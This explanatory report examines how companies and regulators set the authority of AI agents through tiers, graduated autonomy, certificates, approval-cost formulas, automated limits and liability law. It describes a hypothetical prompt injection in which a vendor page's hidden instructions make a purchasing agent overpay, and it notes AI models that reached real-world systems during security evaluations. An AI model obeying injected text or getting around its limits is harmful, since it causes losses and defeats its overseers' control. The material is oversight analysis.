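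Before the agent went live, Dayos scored each type of ticket on three questions. How bad would a mistake be? Can the action be undone? Is it realistic for a human to review each step? The scores put each type into one of three tiers:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | The agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.** Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Resolves the ticket once the user confirms the proposed fix; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
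| **2.** Moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| **3.** High severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | None |

This is a sensible way to use engineers' attention. But access requests are not always "fully reversible." If the agent gives an impostor access to an account, Dayos can revoke it in seconds but cannot recover files the impostor has already copied. Asking the user to confirm doesn't prevent this, because the impostor would confirm.

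The agent can also misclassify individual tickets. People at Dayos assigned each type of ticket to a tier, but the agent reads each request and judges how urgent and complex it is. If it mistakes a security change for a routine access request, it may treat a Tier 3 ticket as Tier 1. Keeping the Tier 3 tools out of the agent's action-space would contain that mistake.

The case study shows how a company can match an agent's authority to risk. It reports savings but not how often the agent gets a ticket wrong.

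### Widening authority in steps

Dayos says it will reconsider some Tier 3 actions as safeguards improve. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has already begun widening its use of agents in phases. From October 2025 it gave its own employees coding agents for use on systems outside critical infrastructure, without connections to external tool servers. While employees used the agents, GovTech built central logging and tested its controls by attacking them. In the second phase, which had only begun in mid-2026, it planned to extend access to other government agencies and then to contractors. GovTech rightly planned to have the controls for each phase ready before granting the wider authority.

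Unlike GovTech's account, *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), a paper from the company Pheo, proposes a numerical test for moving an agent to the next level of authority. The agent has a separate level for each skill. At first a human reviews every draft. Later the human approves each output before it has any outside effect, and finally the agent works alone under monitoring.

To move up, the agent must need few corrections, and fewer than it did three review periods earlier. If the company has a reliable automatic quality score, enough of the agent's outputs must also pass it. A human must then authorise the promotion. The software demotes the agent without anyone's permission as soon as corrections rise too far or the inputs become too unfamiliar. Promotion is harder than demotion because a mistaken promotion can do much more harm than the loss of time that usually follows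 a mistaken demotion.

Under the test as written, an agent that needed no corrections from the start would never qualify, because it could never need fewer. A more serious problem, which Weber and Taneja acknowledge, is that few corrections may only mean that the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend occasionally planting deliberate errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. Their pilot used another AI model to score the quality of an agent's professional advice, and did not test whether promoted agents stay safe.

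*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes a similar progression through four stages, with promotions reversible at every stage. It illustrates the progression with an email agent but does not test it either. So the idea is popular, but there is little evidence that promotion rules give agents more authority at the right time.

### Autonomy certificates

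A company that judges its own agent has an interest in the result. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue an autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the highest of their five levels at which an agent may operate. The certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions and tools, in one environment.

To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company. The issuer would run private tests and either grant the certificate or send the case back. If the developer later added a tool or moved the agent to a new setting, it would have to renew the certificate, though minor changes could be reviewed faster.

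The renewal rule is the best part of the proposal, since an agent's record with one set of tools is weak evidence of how it will perform with another. The rule could also be a burden, because an agent whose supplier changes the model every month might spend much of its time waiting for a new certificate.

A certificate would also cover less than a buyer might think. It could assure a grid company that an agent stops and asks before a consequential action, but not that the person who answers is competent or that the agent should have access to a circuit breaker at all.

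### What an agent can do and what it may do

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil address that second decision. They rate each system on two scales: C1 to C5 for what it can technically do, and A1 to A5 for how much autonomy the company allows it.

The capability rating limits how much authority an agent may hold. An agent rated C4, which can plan and complete open-ended work, may hold at most A4, where people set goals and limits but do not approve individual steps. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they go down a level and ask again. If the risk is still too high at A1, where the agent acts only when a person calls on it, the company should redesign the system.

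ExxonMobil has deployed two systems with one level less authority than their capabilities would allow. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run unsupervised, but a badly chosen repair can corrupt other data, so a human supervises it and approves consequential actions. The second helps engineers work through about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks, but the company only lets it advise because nobody can independently check its conclusions against a known answer, and the company cannot undo the decision once a crew has installed the wrong equipment down a well.

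Under this scheme, a better model raises the maximum authority an agent can be given, but the company still has to decide whether to grant it. The scheme's weak point is the question of acceptable risk, which ExxonMobil answers with its existing internal questionnaires. Zheng and colleagues write that the two deployments demonstrate the framework's effectiveness, but they report no incident rates and no comparison with systems governed differently. The deployments do show that a large company can use the framework and will sometimes limit an agent's authority.

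### When approval is worth its cost

None of these schemes has a rule for deciding when approval is worth the trouble. A simple rule is possible, but the one here is an illustration with invented numbers, and no regulator or company uses it as a standard.

Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, and *H* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. Let *d* be the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and *c* the cost of the review, including delay. Without approval, the expected loss from each action is *p* × *H*. With approval, an error does harm only if the reviewer misses it, so the expected loss falls to *p* × *H* × (1 − *d*), but the company also pays *c*. Approval is cheaper overall when:

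***p* × *H* × *d* > *c***

Suppose an agent is wrong once in 10,000 actions, an error costs $500,000, a reviewer catches 90% of errors, and each review costs $20. Without review, the expected loss is $50 per action. Review prevents $45 of that for $20, so it is worthwhile. If an error cost only $500, review would prevent an expected loss of just 4.5 cents per action, and the company should let the agent act without it.

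*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves an equivalent condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. One consequence is that no single confidence threshold suits every action, because losses, review costs and reviewers' skill differ.

A good record for the agent also changes the formula's result by lowering *p*. With the other numbers unchanged, approval is no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls below about one in 22,500.

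The cost of review is easy to underestimate because, when reviewers are scarce, time spent on one request delays all the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay in the cost of a review, so a check that costs $20 on a quiet afternoon may cost far more when fifty requests are waiting.

If the reviewer in the example catches fewer than 40% of errors (*d* < 0.4), approval costs more than it saves. This doesn't justify letting the agent act alone, because the expected loss would then be the full $50. The formula only compares acting with approval and acting without it. It omits the option of forbidding the action, which may be best when errors are expensive and reviewers rarely catch them.

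### Where the average misleads

Expected loss is an average, which can be a poor guide when a single loss could bankrupt the company. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of losing $20 million, and a $20 review would remove nine-tenths of that risk. The review would save $18 on average, so by the formula it isn't worth doing. But if the agent takes 10,000 such actions a year, the company faces a 1% annual chance of losing $20 million. If that loss would bankrupt the company, $200,000 a year is a reasonable price for reducing the chance to 0.1%. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, even though it costs more than it pays out on average.

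An agent can also repeat the same mistake many times before anyone reviews its work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a vendor's catalogue page containing hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows them and pays 20% too much on forty purchases before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread one page would have made one bad order.

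Correlation by itself leaves the average loss unchanged, but forty failures at once can do more than forty times the damage of one, as when every hospital in a region loses power on the same night. Correlation also raises the value of the first review above what the formula gives, because a person who catches the first bad order may prevent the other thirty-nine.

Darapaneni and colleagues build this into a model in which the harm from each unreviewed action rises with the share of actions left unreviewed. When that harm starts at about three-tenths of the cost of a review, the lowest-cost policy in their example leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. When it starts at eight-tenths, the policy leaves 8% unreviewed. They stress that nobody has measured the inputs in a real deployment, so the percentages show only how sharply the lowest-cost policy can change.

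An average test score can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose an agent handles nine kinds of task perfectly but always fails at the tenth, which is the emergency. It scores 90% overall, higher than an agent that scores 85% on every kind of task. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* addresses this problem by setting a maximum rate for each critical kind of error. An agent that exceeds any of these limits fails, whatever its average.

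Supporters of this view therefore need fixed rules alongside the formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an agent refer a decision to a human if its chance of success is too low, if the cost is above a set budget, or if the action is irreversible. The third condition applies even when the agent is almost certain to be right. On irreversible actions, then, this view matches the stricter one, and the formula applies to the large middle range of actions whose errors a company could tolerate and correct.

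### Whether a good record predicts a rare emergency

The main objection to letting authority grow with evidence is that an agent builds its record mostly on ordinary days, while the worst losses tend to come in unusual conditions. Part of the problem is the amount of evidence needed. To be 95% confident that an agent errs less than once in 1,000 cases, a company needs about 2,995 independent cases without an error. To be equally confident that the error rate is below one in 22,500, the rate at which approval stopped being worthwhile, it would need about 67,400.

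The cases also have to be independent, and often they are not. A thousand invoices from one supplier share a template, so they are much weaker evidence than a thousand invoices from different suppliers. Similarly, three thousand successful switching operations in mild weather provide almost no evidence of how an agent would perform in an ice storm.

A record can go out of date even if the agent doesn't change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that a firm has tested under certain assumptions about market volatility. If a crash breaks those assumptions, the evidence no longer applies, even though the model and its tools are the same. The firm should then lower the agent's limits, require approval or let it only make recommendations.

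This is a good reply to the objection because it ties authority to the conditions in which the agent earned it. An agent that has proven itself only in normal conditions would have authority only in those conditions. The reply depends on noticing that conditions have changed, which is easy when a market index falls 10% and harder when three small faults combine in a way nobody has seen before.

Human correction can also make an agent's record misleading. Suppose an agent drafts 100 plans, five of them bad, and an operator fixes all five. If the company judges the agent by the corrected plans, it sees a perfect score and may decide the operator is unnecessary. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) warns that oversight can hide an agent's deterioration in this way. The company should score the drafts before anyone corrects them.

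### Whether authority ever comes back down

The other worry is that an agent's level of authority will only go up. Each promotion saves money immediately, while the risk it adds may go unnoticed for years. Managers are also reluctant to explain why the night shift needs more people again. Automation bias adds to the problem, since MDDI links it to systems that have performed reliably in the past, and those are the systems that graduated autonomy promotes.

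Small design choices can have the same effect. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, asks for approval before it edits files, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval for a command-line command can be permanent for the project, although such commands can do far more damage than file edits. CodeBuddy asks again if a later command looks suspicious, so the protection depends on software recognising suspicious commands.

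Some evidence suggests that experienced users keep paying attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* covers a study by the AI company Anthropic of millions of interactions with its products. Experienced users of its coding agent more often let it proceed without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from approving actions to watching for trouble. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code if they interrupt too late, but on a power grid an interruption that comes a minute late may be useless.

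The better answer is to make demotion routine. Weber and Taneja's system demotes agents automatically for each skill, and Zheng and colleagues let a company lower an agent's permitted level without reassessing its capability. An agent's limit may shrink while an order it had permission for is still waiting in a queue. Shajari's software handles this by numbering each version of the agent's authority and rejecting any order approved under an old one. It worked in tests with a simulated trading system, which is encouraging, but those conditions are very different from a live control room.

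Demoting an agent also requires people who can take the work back, and IMDA warns that employees can lose basic skills when agents take over entry-level work.

### How the grid company would apply this view

The invented grid company might start with these rules and write down in advance what would change them:

| Action | Authority at the start | What could widen it | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
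| **Read sensor data** | Agent acts alone | Access to more sensors as data protection improves | Signs of tampering or a data leak |
| **Propose a switching plan** | Agent acts alone; an operator carries out the plan | Longer plans, covering more of the network | A rise in the share of drafts that operators correct |
| **Reconnect a line** | An operator approves each one | Agent acts alone on lines whose breakers crews physically lock open while they work, in weather its record covers | Any wrong reconnection, a new model, or a storm |
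| **Cut power to a district** | The shift supervisor decides | Nothing at present | Repeated bad recommendations |

Reconnection shows why the formula needs a fixed rule beside it. Suppose an operator takes ten minutes to reach the repair crew by phone, and the wait costs 5,000 households $1 each, so review costs $5,000. If the company values a worker's life at $20 million and keeps the earlier figures for *p* and *d*, the call saves only $1,800, so under the formula the agent should close the breaker without calling. Few people would accept that, because the crew would carry all of the risk so that each household could have its lights back ten minutes sooner. The company should keep the call wherever a closed breaker could kill someone, and let the agent earn authority only where a lock makes that impossible.

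Even there, progress would be slow. A company that reconnects 300 lines a year would need about ten years without a mistake to show that the agent's error rate is below one in 1,000. It could pool records with other companies that use the same agent on similar equipment, or test the agent in a simulator, although a simulator contains only the emergencies its designers thought of.

The company will probably never collect enough real cases of cutting power to justify giving the agent more authority over it, so the supervisor keeps that decision however well the agent does everything else.

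The storm rule withdraws the agent's authority over reconnections just when dozens of lines are down and every operator is busy. The company would have to staff its storm shifts as if the agent had never earned that authority, and would lose much of the savings expected from promoting it.

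## The view that agents should act at machine speed inside automated limits

Sending hard decisions back to a person in an emergency works only if that person can respond in time. People who hold the third view think that on some systems nobody can, so they would let the agent act without asking, within automated limits. People would still be in control because they would write those limits beforehand.

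### The argument from speed and volume

Yazdinejad and colleagues describe a "governance latency gap", which occurs when a system has to act to stay safe before any person could judge or authorise the action. If a compromised substation must be isolated within milliseconds, requiring human approval has the same effect as banning the response.

The volume of requests is a separate problem for human reviewers. The security company CrowdStrike estimates that an attacking agent can issue about 1,500 commands an hour, according to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026), a Russian news article on the speed of automated attacks. If a defending agent worked at that rate and a reviewer spent ten seconds on each request, every hour of the agent's work would need more than four hours of review. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale.

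The arguments from speed and volume justify different kinds of authority. Speed justifies an agent acting alone only in emergencies, and only when waiting would do more harm than a mistake. Volume justifies it during routine operations, but mostly for actions too minor to be worth a reviewer's time. Neither argument justifies an agent taking a rare and serious action alone when the action could wait ten minutes for review.

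Both arguments also assume that people can write limits under which even the agent's worst permitted action would be tolerable. Most of the disagreement is about this assumption. If a company removes the reviewer but cannot say what the worst permitted action would be, its limits do not replace the reviewer.

### How fast attacks now move

Cyber defence is the main example because attackers have agents too. Security companies measure breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access to a network and the move to a second machine. After that move, disconnecting the first machine no longer ends the attack. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. In 2018 the average was almost two hours. Salivio (2026) reports in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* that in one intrusion the thieves began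 copying data out within four minutes.

Those averages cover intrusions with and without AI. In a 2026 campaign against Argentine healthcare organisations, an attacking agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a defence blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five scrambled passwords from a server that manages logins. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, another security company, found that AI-driven attacks issue a command every 1.4 seconds, compared with every 23.9 seconds for a human attacker (The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals*).

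Other attacks leave defenders more time. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the same researchers studied an AI-assisted breach of a company network that took just under ten hours. Defenders also lose time after noticing an attack. In September 2026 intruders broke into the ticketing system of DIVD, a Dutch institute that reports security flaws, and then used AI agents against the institute. Its team detected them in 19 minutes but needed 19 hours to prepare a first response and nine more to contain the attack. An agent with permission to disconnect the ticketing system might have saved most of that time, but a duty officer with the same permission might have done so too.

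On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency found that the attackers' tools worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and were cheap to run. But the tools exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC said ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools are also noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily for now.

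This weakens the argument from speed considerably. If a company deletes a forgotten password from a public server, it does not need an agent to fight off whoever would have found it. Some good practice is automatic but does not require an AI agent with discretion. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the NCSC's advice includes two such measures, rate limits on accounts and decoys that no legitimate user would touch.

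A narrower version of the argument still holds because organisations are slow to follow good practice. *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* reports figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that the median time to fully fix a flaw that attackers were already exploiting was 43 days in 2026, up from 32 a year earlier. Until they fix the flaw, organisations still have to respond to break-ins.

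### What a defending agent could do alone

Isolating a machine and revoking a credential are the natural candidates for action at machine speed. To isolate a laptop, software blocks its network traffic, usually leaving one channel open for the security team. To revoke a credential, software cancels a password or access key, and the owner has to get a new one. If the agent wrongly isolates an office laptop, an employee loses perhaps an hour of work. If it uses the same tool to wrongly isolate the server that a hospital uses to check drug doses, patients could be hurt.

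A permission to "isolate machines" is therefore not specific enough. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose that operators write an "autonomy envelope" for each defensive system, listing the actions the system may take alone and the equipment it may never alter, such as protection relays. The envelope also sets a time after which each action lapses unless a person renews it, and a fallback for when sensors fail. Under a second set of rules, the escalation thresholds, the system must ask a person or drop to a mode with less authority if an action has run too long, if its confidence is too low, or if the risk or the effect on other organisations is too high.

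The confidence threshold is the weakest of these, since an agent can be confident and wrong. A clock and a list of who owns each machine are better, because ordinary software can check them without relying on the agent's judgement. The proposal also has no operating record yet. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe defence systems that freely choose their responses as "largely conceptual or early stage".

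An attacker could also use a fast defence against its owner. If the agent revokes any credential after ten failed logins, they can lock the night shift out of a control room by typing ten wrong passwords for each operator. The envelope should exclude operators' accounts from automatic revocation, or require the agent to leave at least one working login for every critical post.

The main objection comes from Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, who argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers do (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success, because the break-in either works or fails, and a failure often does the attacker little harm. Defenders get no such signal, and they work on the live systems they are trying to protect. A bad firewall rule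 can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Chismon concluded that a human has to weigh each action and be accountable for it, and that organisations cannot yet rely on agentic defence.

Chismon's examples are patches and firewall rules, which change how a whole system works. His objection applies much less to isolating one laptop for twenty minutes. The NCSC's own framework allows for this difference by grading defensive actions on their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, replying to Chismon in Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, suggests approving classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance and keeping human approval for changes with broad or uncertain effects.

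That is sensible, but somebody has to establish that an action is low-risk. A server that looks unimportant may feed data to one that matters. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Chismon thinks this needs more research, for example into whether AI can use traffic logs to show that an organisation knows every route clients use to connect.

The NCSC does not oppose the idea in principle. It plans a national system called Cyber Shield, in which some agents would probe critical infrastructure for weaknesses while others defended it in real time. The infrastructure's owners would keep control of the agents. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* notes that the plan has no timeline and that one of the six functions the system needs, fully autonomous repair of flaws, does not exist yet.

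### Kinds of automated limit

An automated limit sits outside the model, in the software or hardware that carries out the agent's requests. If the payment system rejects anything above $500, for example, the agent's reasoning makes no difference. The main kinds have different gaps:

| Limit | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow credential** | The agent's login opens only the systems its task needs, and expires afterwards | The agent misuses a system it does need |
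| **Spending cap** | Payment software rejects transfers above a set amount | The agent makes many small payments, if no cap covers the total |
| **Rate limit** | Software counts actions and stops the agent after a set number per hour | One action does all the damage |
| **Forbidden action** | Software rejects certain commands, or any command to certain equipment | The agent reaches the same result by another route |
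| **Refusal by default** | Software rejects whatever no rule permits | The agent misuses a permitted action, or cannot take a useful one that nobody foresaw |

A company needs several of these limits together. For example, an agent allowed to isolate five computers every ten minutes could disconnect all 500 of a company's computers in under 17 hours if it misread a routine software update as an attack. A second limit of 20 isolated computers at any one time would stop it within 40 minutes.

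Where fixed rules cannot define the danger, as with harmful text, IMDA recommends using another AI model as a check. This is a weaker safeguard because the second model can also be wrong. Every limit also works only if the agent cannot alter or get around it. That is not a safe assumption, given that AI models from four companies reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026.

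### Terminal 3's payroll agent

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, gave IMDA a detailed example of its payroll agent. Each month, the agent calculates gross and net salaries and government-mandated contributions, checks expense claims, cross-references account details and pays the staff.

Before each cycle, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential valid only for that cycle. It specifies which employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, and the categories and maximum amounts for expenses. It also caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin that the director declares in advance.

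Salaries and bank account numbers stay inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of hardware that other software cannot read or alter. The agent sees only meaningless reference codes in their place, so a hidden instruction in an expense claim cannot trick it into revealing somebody's salary.

The sealed hardware checks each action the agent requests against the credential. It blocks any action the credential doesn't allow, whether the cause was a reasoning error or an attack. A tamper-proof log records every step, including blocked actions.

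Suppose base salaries come to $400,000 and the margin is 5%, so the ceiling is $420,000. The hardware would block a $900,000 payout, however the agent had arrived at that figure. But if the agent accepted $6,000 of false taxi claims, each within the permitted category and amount, the payment would go through as long as the total stayed under the ceiling. The most the company can lose by overpaying is about $20,000 a month, and it can decide in advance whether to accept that risk. The hardware would also enforce a wrong contribution rate if the director had entered one.

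The case study describes the design but gives no error rates or results of attempted attacks. It is also a better example of the argument from volume than of the argument from speed. Payroll happens once a month and could wait an hour, so the director could also approve the final transfer with little disruption. The automated limits are most useful for the hundreds of small checks before the transfer, which nobody would review carefully.

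### Relays and trading halts

Supporters can point out that people already trust machines to act alone on critical systems. A protection relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second if the readings match a fault. No operator could react in time to save the equipment.

Stock exchanges stop trading automatically in a similar way. In the United States, for most of the trading day, trading in all shares halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. At 20%, trading stops until the next day. These halts took effect four times in March 2020. The automated system acts quickly to give people time to think before they decide what to do.

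Simple rules can misfire too. On 24 August 2015 a separate rule that pauses trading in individual securities took effect 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, according to staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Relays contributed to the blackout of August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments' task force reported in 2004 that heavy load and low voltage on a major Ohio line had produced readings like those of a short circuit, so a relay disconnected the line even though it had no fault. The failure then spread across the region in about seven minutes.

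### Knight Capital and the Patriot missiles

The failure at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, shows what can happen when fast machines have poor limits. On 1 August 2012, the firm lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of faulty trading. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders reactivated it. While handling 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market and made more than 4 million trades.

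Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no automatic control enforced it. By the end, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Its staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse. The case therefore supports automated limits more than it counts against them, since a working cap would have stopped the trading early, which the staff failed to do.

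The Patriot case is harder for supporters. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 report on the Tornado found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, using criteria that were too broad for the conditions in Iraq. The aircraft also failed to answer the battery's electronic identification query, probably because its equipment was faulty.

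The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. According to the report, if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. So a human made the decision, but with little information besides the machine's classification.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile defense system's operating protocol was largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 batteries operating, the system had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could occur. The board recommended more operator involvement.

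The number of actions an agent takes is also a reason to doubt the third view. An agent that takes 1,500 actions an hour takes about 13 million a year. If one action in a million is a serious error, the company will have about 13 serious errors a year.

### Whether the precedents transfer to agents

A relay follows a fixed rule, so an engineer can apply thousands of combinations of current and voltage to it in a workshop and confirm that it opens the breaker when it should. An agent chooses among actions, and there can be too many possible choices to test. For example, if it may isolate any ten of a company's 500 computers, it has roughly 250 billion billion possible selections.

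The record of relays is thus much stronger evidence for trusting the limit around an agent than for trusting the agent. A spending cap works much like a relay. It compares a number with a preset value and blocks the action if the number is too high, and an engineer can test it in an afternoon. The company then has to set the limit so that even the worst choice of ten computers is tolerable, for instance by excluding every machine the control room needs.

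Such limits tend to fail when they depend on the system's own judgement, as the Patriot case shows. A rule that lets a crew fire at incoming missiles is reasonable, but it didn't protect an aircraft that the system had classified as a missile. "Isolate compromised machines" has the same weakness, because the agent itself judges whether a machine is compromised. A limit is safer when it refers to things that other equipment can measure, such as the number of machines, the minutes elapsed or the amount of money.

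Relays and trading halts also mostly stop things. Wrongly stopping something is often safer than wrongly starting it, though not always, as the 2003 blackout showed. These precedents don't support letting an agent start things too, such as by closing a breaker or sending a payment.

### Which actions leave no time

An agent needs authority to act alone in an emergency only if three things are true. A person could not respond in time, waiting would do more harm than a wrong action, and a simple device could not do the job. Supporters tend to dwell on the first condition, but the third rules out many of their best examples:

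| Situation | Time available | Who or what should act |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a power line | A fraction of a second | A relay |
| Intruder spreading from an office laptop | From under a minute to hours | An agent isolates the laptop; a person reviews it |
| Network slowly becoming overloaded | Minutes to hours | An operator, with a plan from the agent |
| Sound line out of service after a storm | As long as customers can cope without power | An operator, or an agent where a lock protects the crew |
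| Known software flaw | Days, or less once attackers exploit it | Engineers, with a fix that an agent may draft |

The second row is the strongest case for an agent because the danger is urgent, the response takes some judgement, and a mistake is easy to reverse. An analyst who takes ten minutes to respond would be in time for an average intrusion but too late for the fastest ones. Temporary isolation gives the analyst those ten minutes, much as a trading halt gives investors time.

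Emergencies that end in seconds often begin slowly. In the 2003 blackout, the alarm software in the Ohio utility's control room failed almost two hours before the final collapse, and its operators did not realise how many lines they were losing. The task force found that cutting at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout. People had time to order the cut but did not know it was needed. An agent that could only read the sensors and raise the alarm might have been enough.

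### What the grid company's agent could do

Under this view, the grid company might write the following rules:

| Action | What the agent may do alone | Automated limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Read sensor data** | Everything | A credential that cannot change anything; approved connections only |
| **Propose a switching plan** | Everything | Software rejects any plan that would overload a line in simulation |
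| **Reconnect a line** | Lines whose breakers crews physically lock open while they work | One attempt per line; a maximum number per hour |
| **Cut power to a district** | Up to 20,000 customers in total, when a separate instrument shows that the network is close to collapse | No district with a hospital; no further cuts after 15 minutes without the supervisor's approval |

The agent could also isolate office computers and revoke ordinary staff credentials during a cyberattack, within limits on the number and duration.

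In the third row, the reason for machine speed is the number of lines to handle, since nothing spreads while a line is off. When a storm takes down forty lines, the operators are too busy to consider each one quickly. The lock protects the crew whatever the agent does. Many utilities already use automatic reclosers, simple devices that restore a line after a brief fault. Crews disable them before starting work.

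The fourth row goes beyond what Yazdinejad and colleagues recommend, because their envelope forbids physical switching without human authorisation. The instrument in the table has to be separate from the sensors that the agent reads, or a hacker who falsified those readings could make the agent black out a district. If power came back automatically when the 15-minute limit expired, the returning demand could restart the collapse, so the district should stay off until the supervisor decides.

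The agent also probably doesn't need this authority. The grid's relays already cut power fast enough, but they cut off districts in an order that was fixed long ago. The agent could propose a new order every hour, using current information about hospitals, weather and line loads, and the supervisor could approve it while the network was stable. The relays would then follow that order in an emergency, so a person would still choose which districts lose power without slowing the response. This approach would fail when conditions changed sharply within the hour, and the company would have to judge whether that happens often enough to justify letting an agent cut power on its own.

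## The view that legal responsibility should set the limits

People who hold the fourth view think the law should settle who must pay or face punishment when an agent does harm, and let that party choose the agent's limits. They think no regulator can know enough to set those limits for every organization. To tell a grid company when its agent may reconnect a line, a regulator would have to know about the line, the weather, the repair crews' habits and the agent's record. It would need the same level of detail for every hospital and bank that uses agents.

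### The argument

The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that making companies pay for harm tends to work better than regulating them when the companies know more about their risks than the regulator does. It tends to work worse when they could not pay for the harm they might cause, or could expect to avoid a lawsuit.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of starting a $10 million fire. If the grid company must pay for the fire, it has a reason to spend up to $100,000 a year on a precaution that would remove the risk. The precaution might be an approval checkpoint, a ban on reconnecting lines in high wind, or a better sensor. The company can choose the cheapest, and no official has to know which it is.

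Companies usually know more than regulators. In the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, Fiona Phillips of Marks & Clerk says that the institutions responsible for safety lack developers' technical expertise and their awareness of what happens inside the models. But she gives this as a reason that developers are hard to hold to account. A judge deciding whether a company was careless needs much of the knowledge that regulators lack, although it helps that the judge is looking at one accident that has already happened.

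This view is close to current American policy. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress that the creators of AI should be liable for what they build. His position differs slightly from this view, because the company that trained a model did not decide to let an agent close circuit breakers in a storm. If only the model's creator had to pay, the grid company would have little reason to be careful.

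### How agency law treats a human agent

Courts have long applied agency law to cases where an *agent*, traditionally a human, acts on behalf of a *principal*, which can be a person or a company. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* explains the American rules as set out in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that judges often follow.

An agent has *actual authority* when the principal has communicated, in words or by conduct, that the agent may act. A company that tells a purchasing clerk to spend up to $10,000 has given express authority. If managers watch the clerk order $12,000 of cable every spring and never object, they have probably given implied authority for those orders too.

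*Apparent authority* depends on what the principal's actions lead outsiders to reasonably believe. Suppose the company cuts the clerk's limit to $5,000 but doesn't tell its suppliers. A supplier who has filled the clerk's orders for years can probably still make the company pay for a $9,000 order. The principal can also *ratify* an unauthorised act afterwards by knowingly accepting its benefits.

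Some of this applies to software. Mondaq suggests that settings and permission toggles could show express authority, and that a user who repeatedly lets an agent do something may have given implied authority. A grid company that watched its agent shift load between lines for six months would therefore struggle to argue that it never allowed this.

### Why agency law fits software poorly

An agency relationship requires the agent's consent, which software cannot give in the legal sense. Software also cannot own property, owe a duty or pay damages. A court therefore has to attribute liability to a person or company, as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains.

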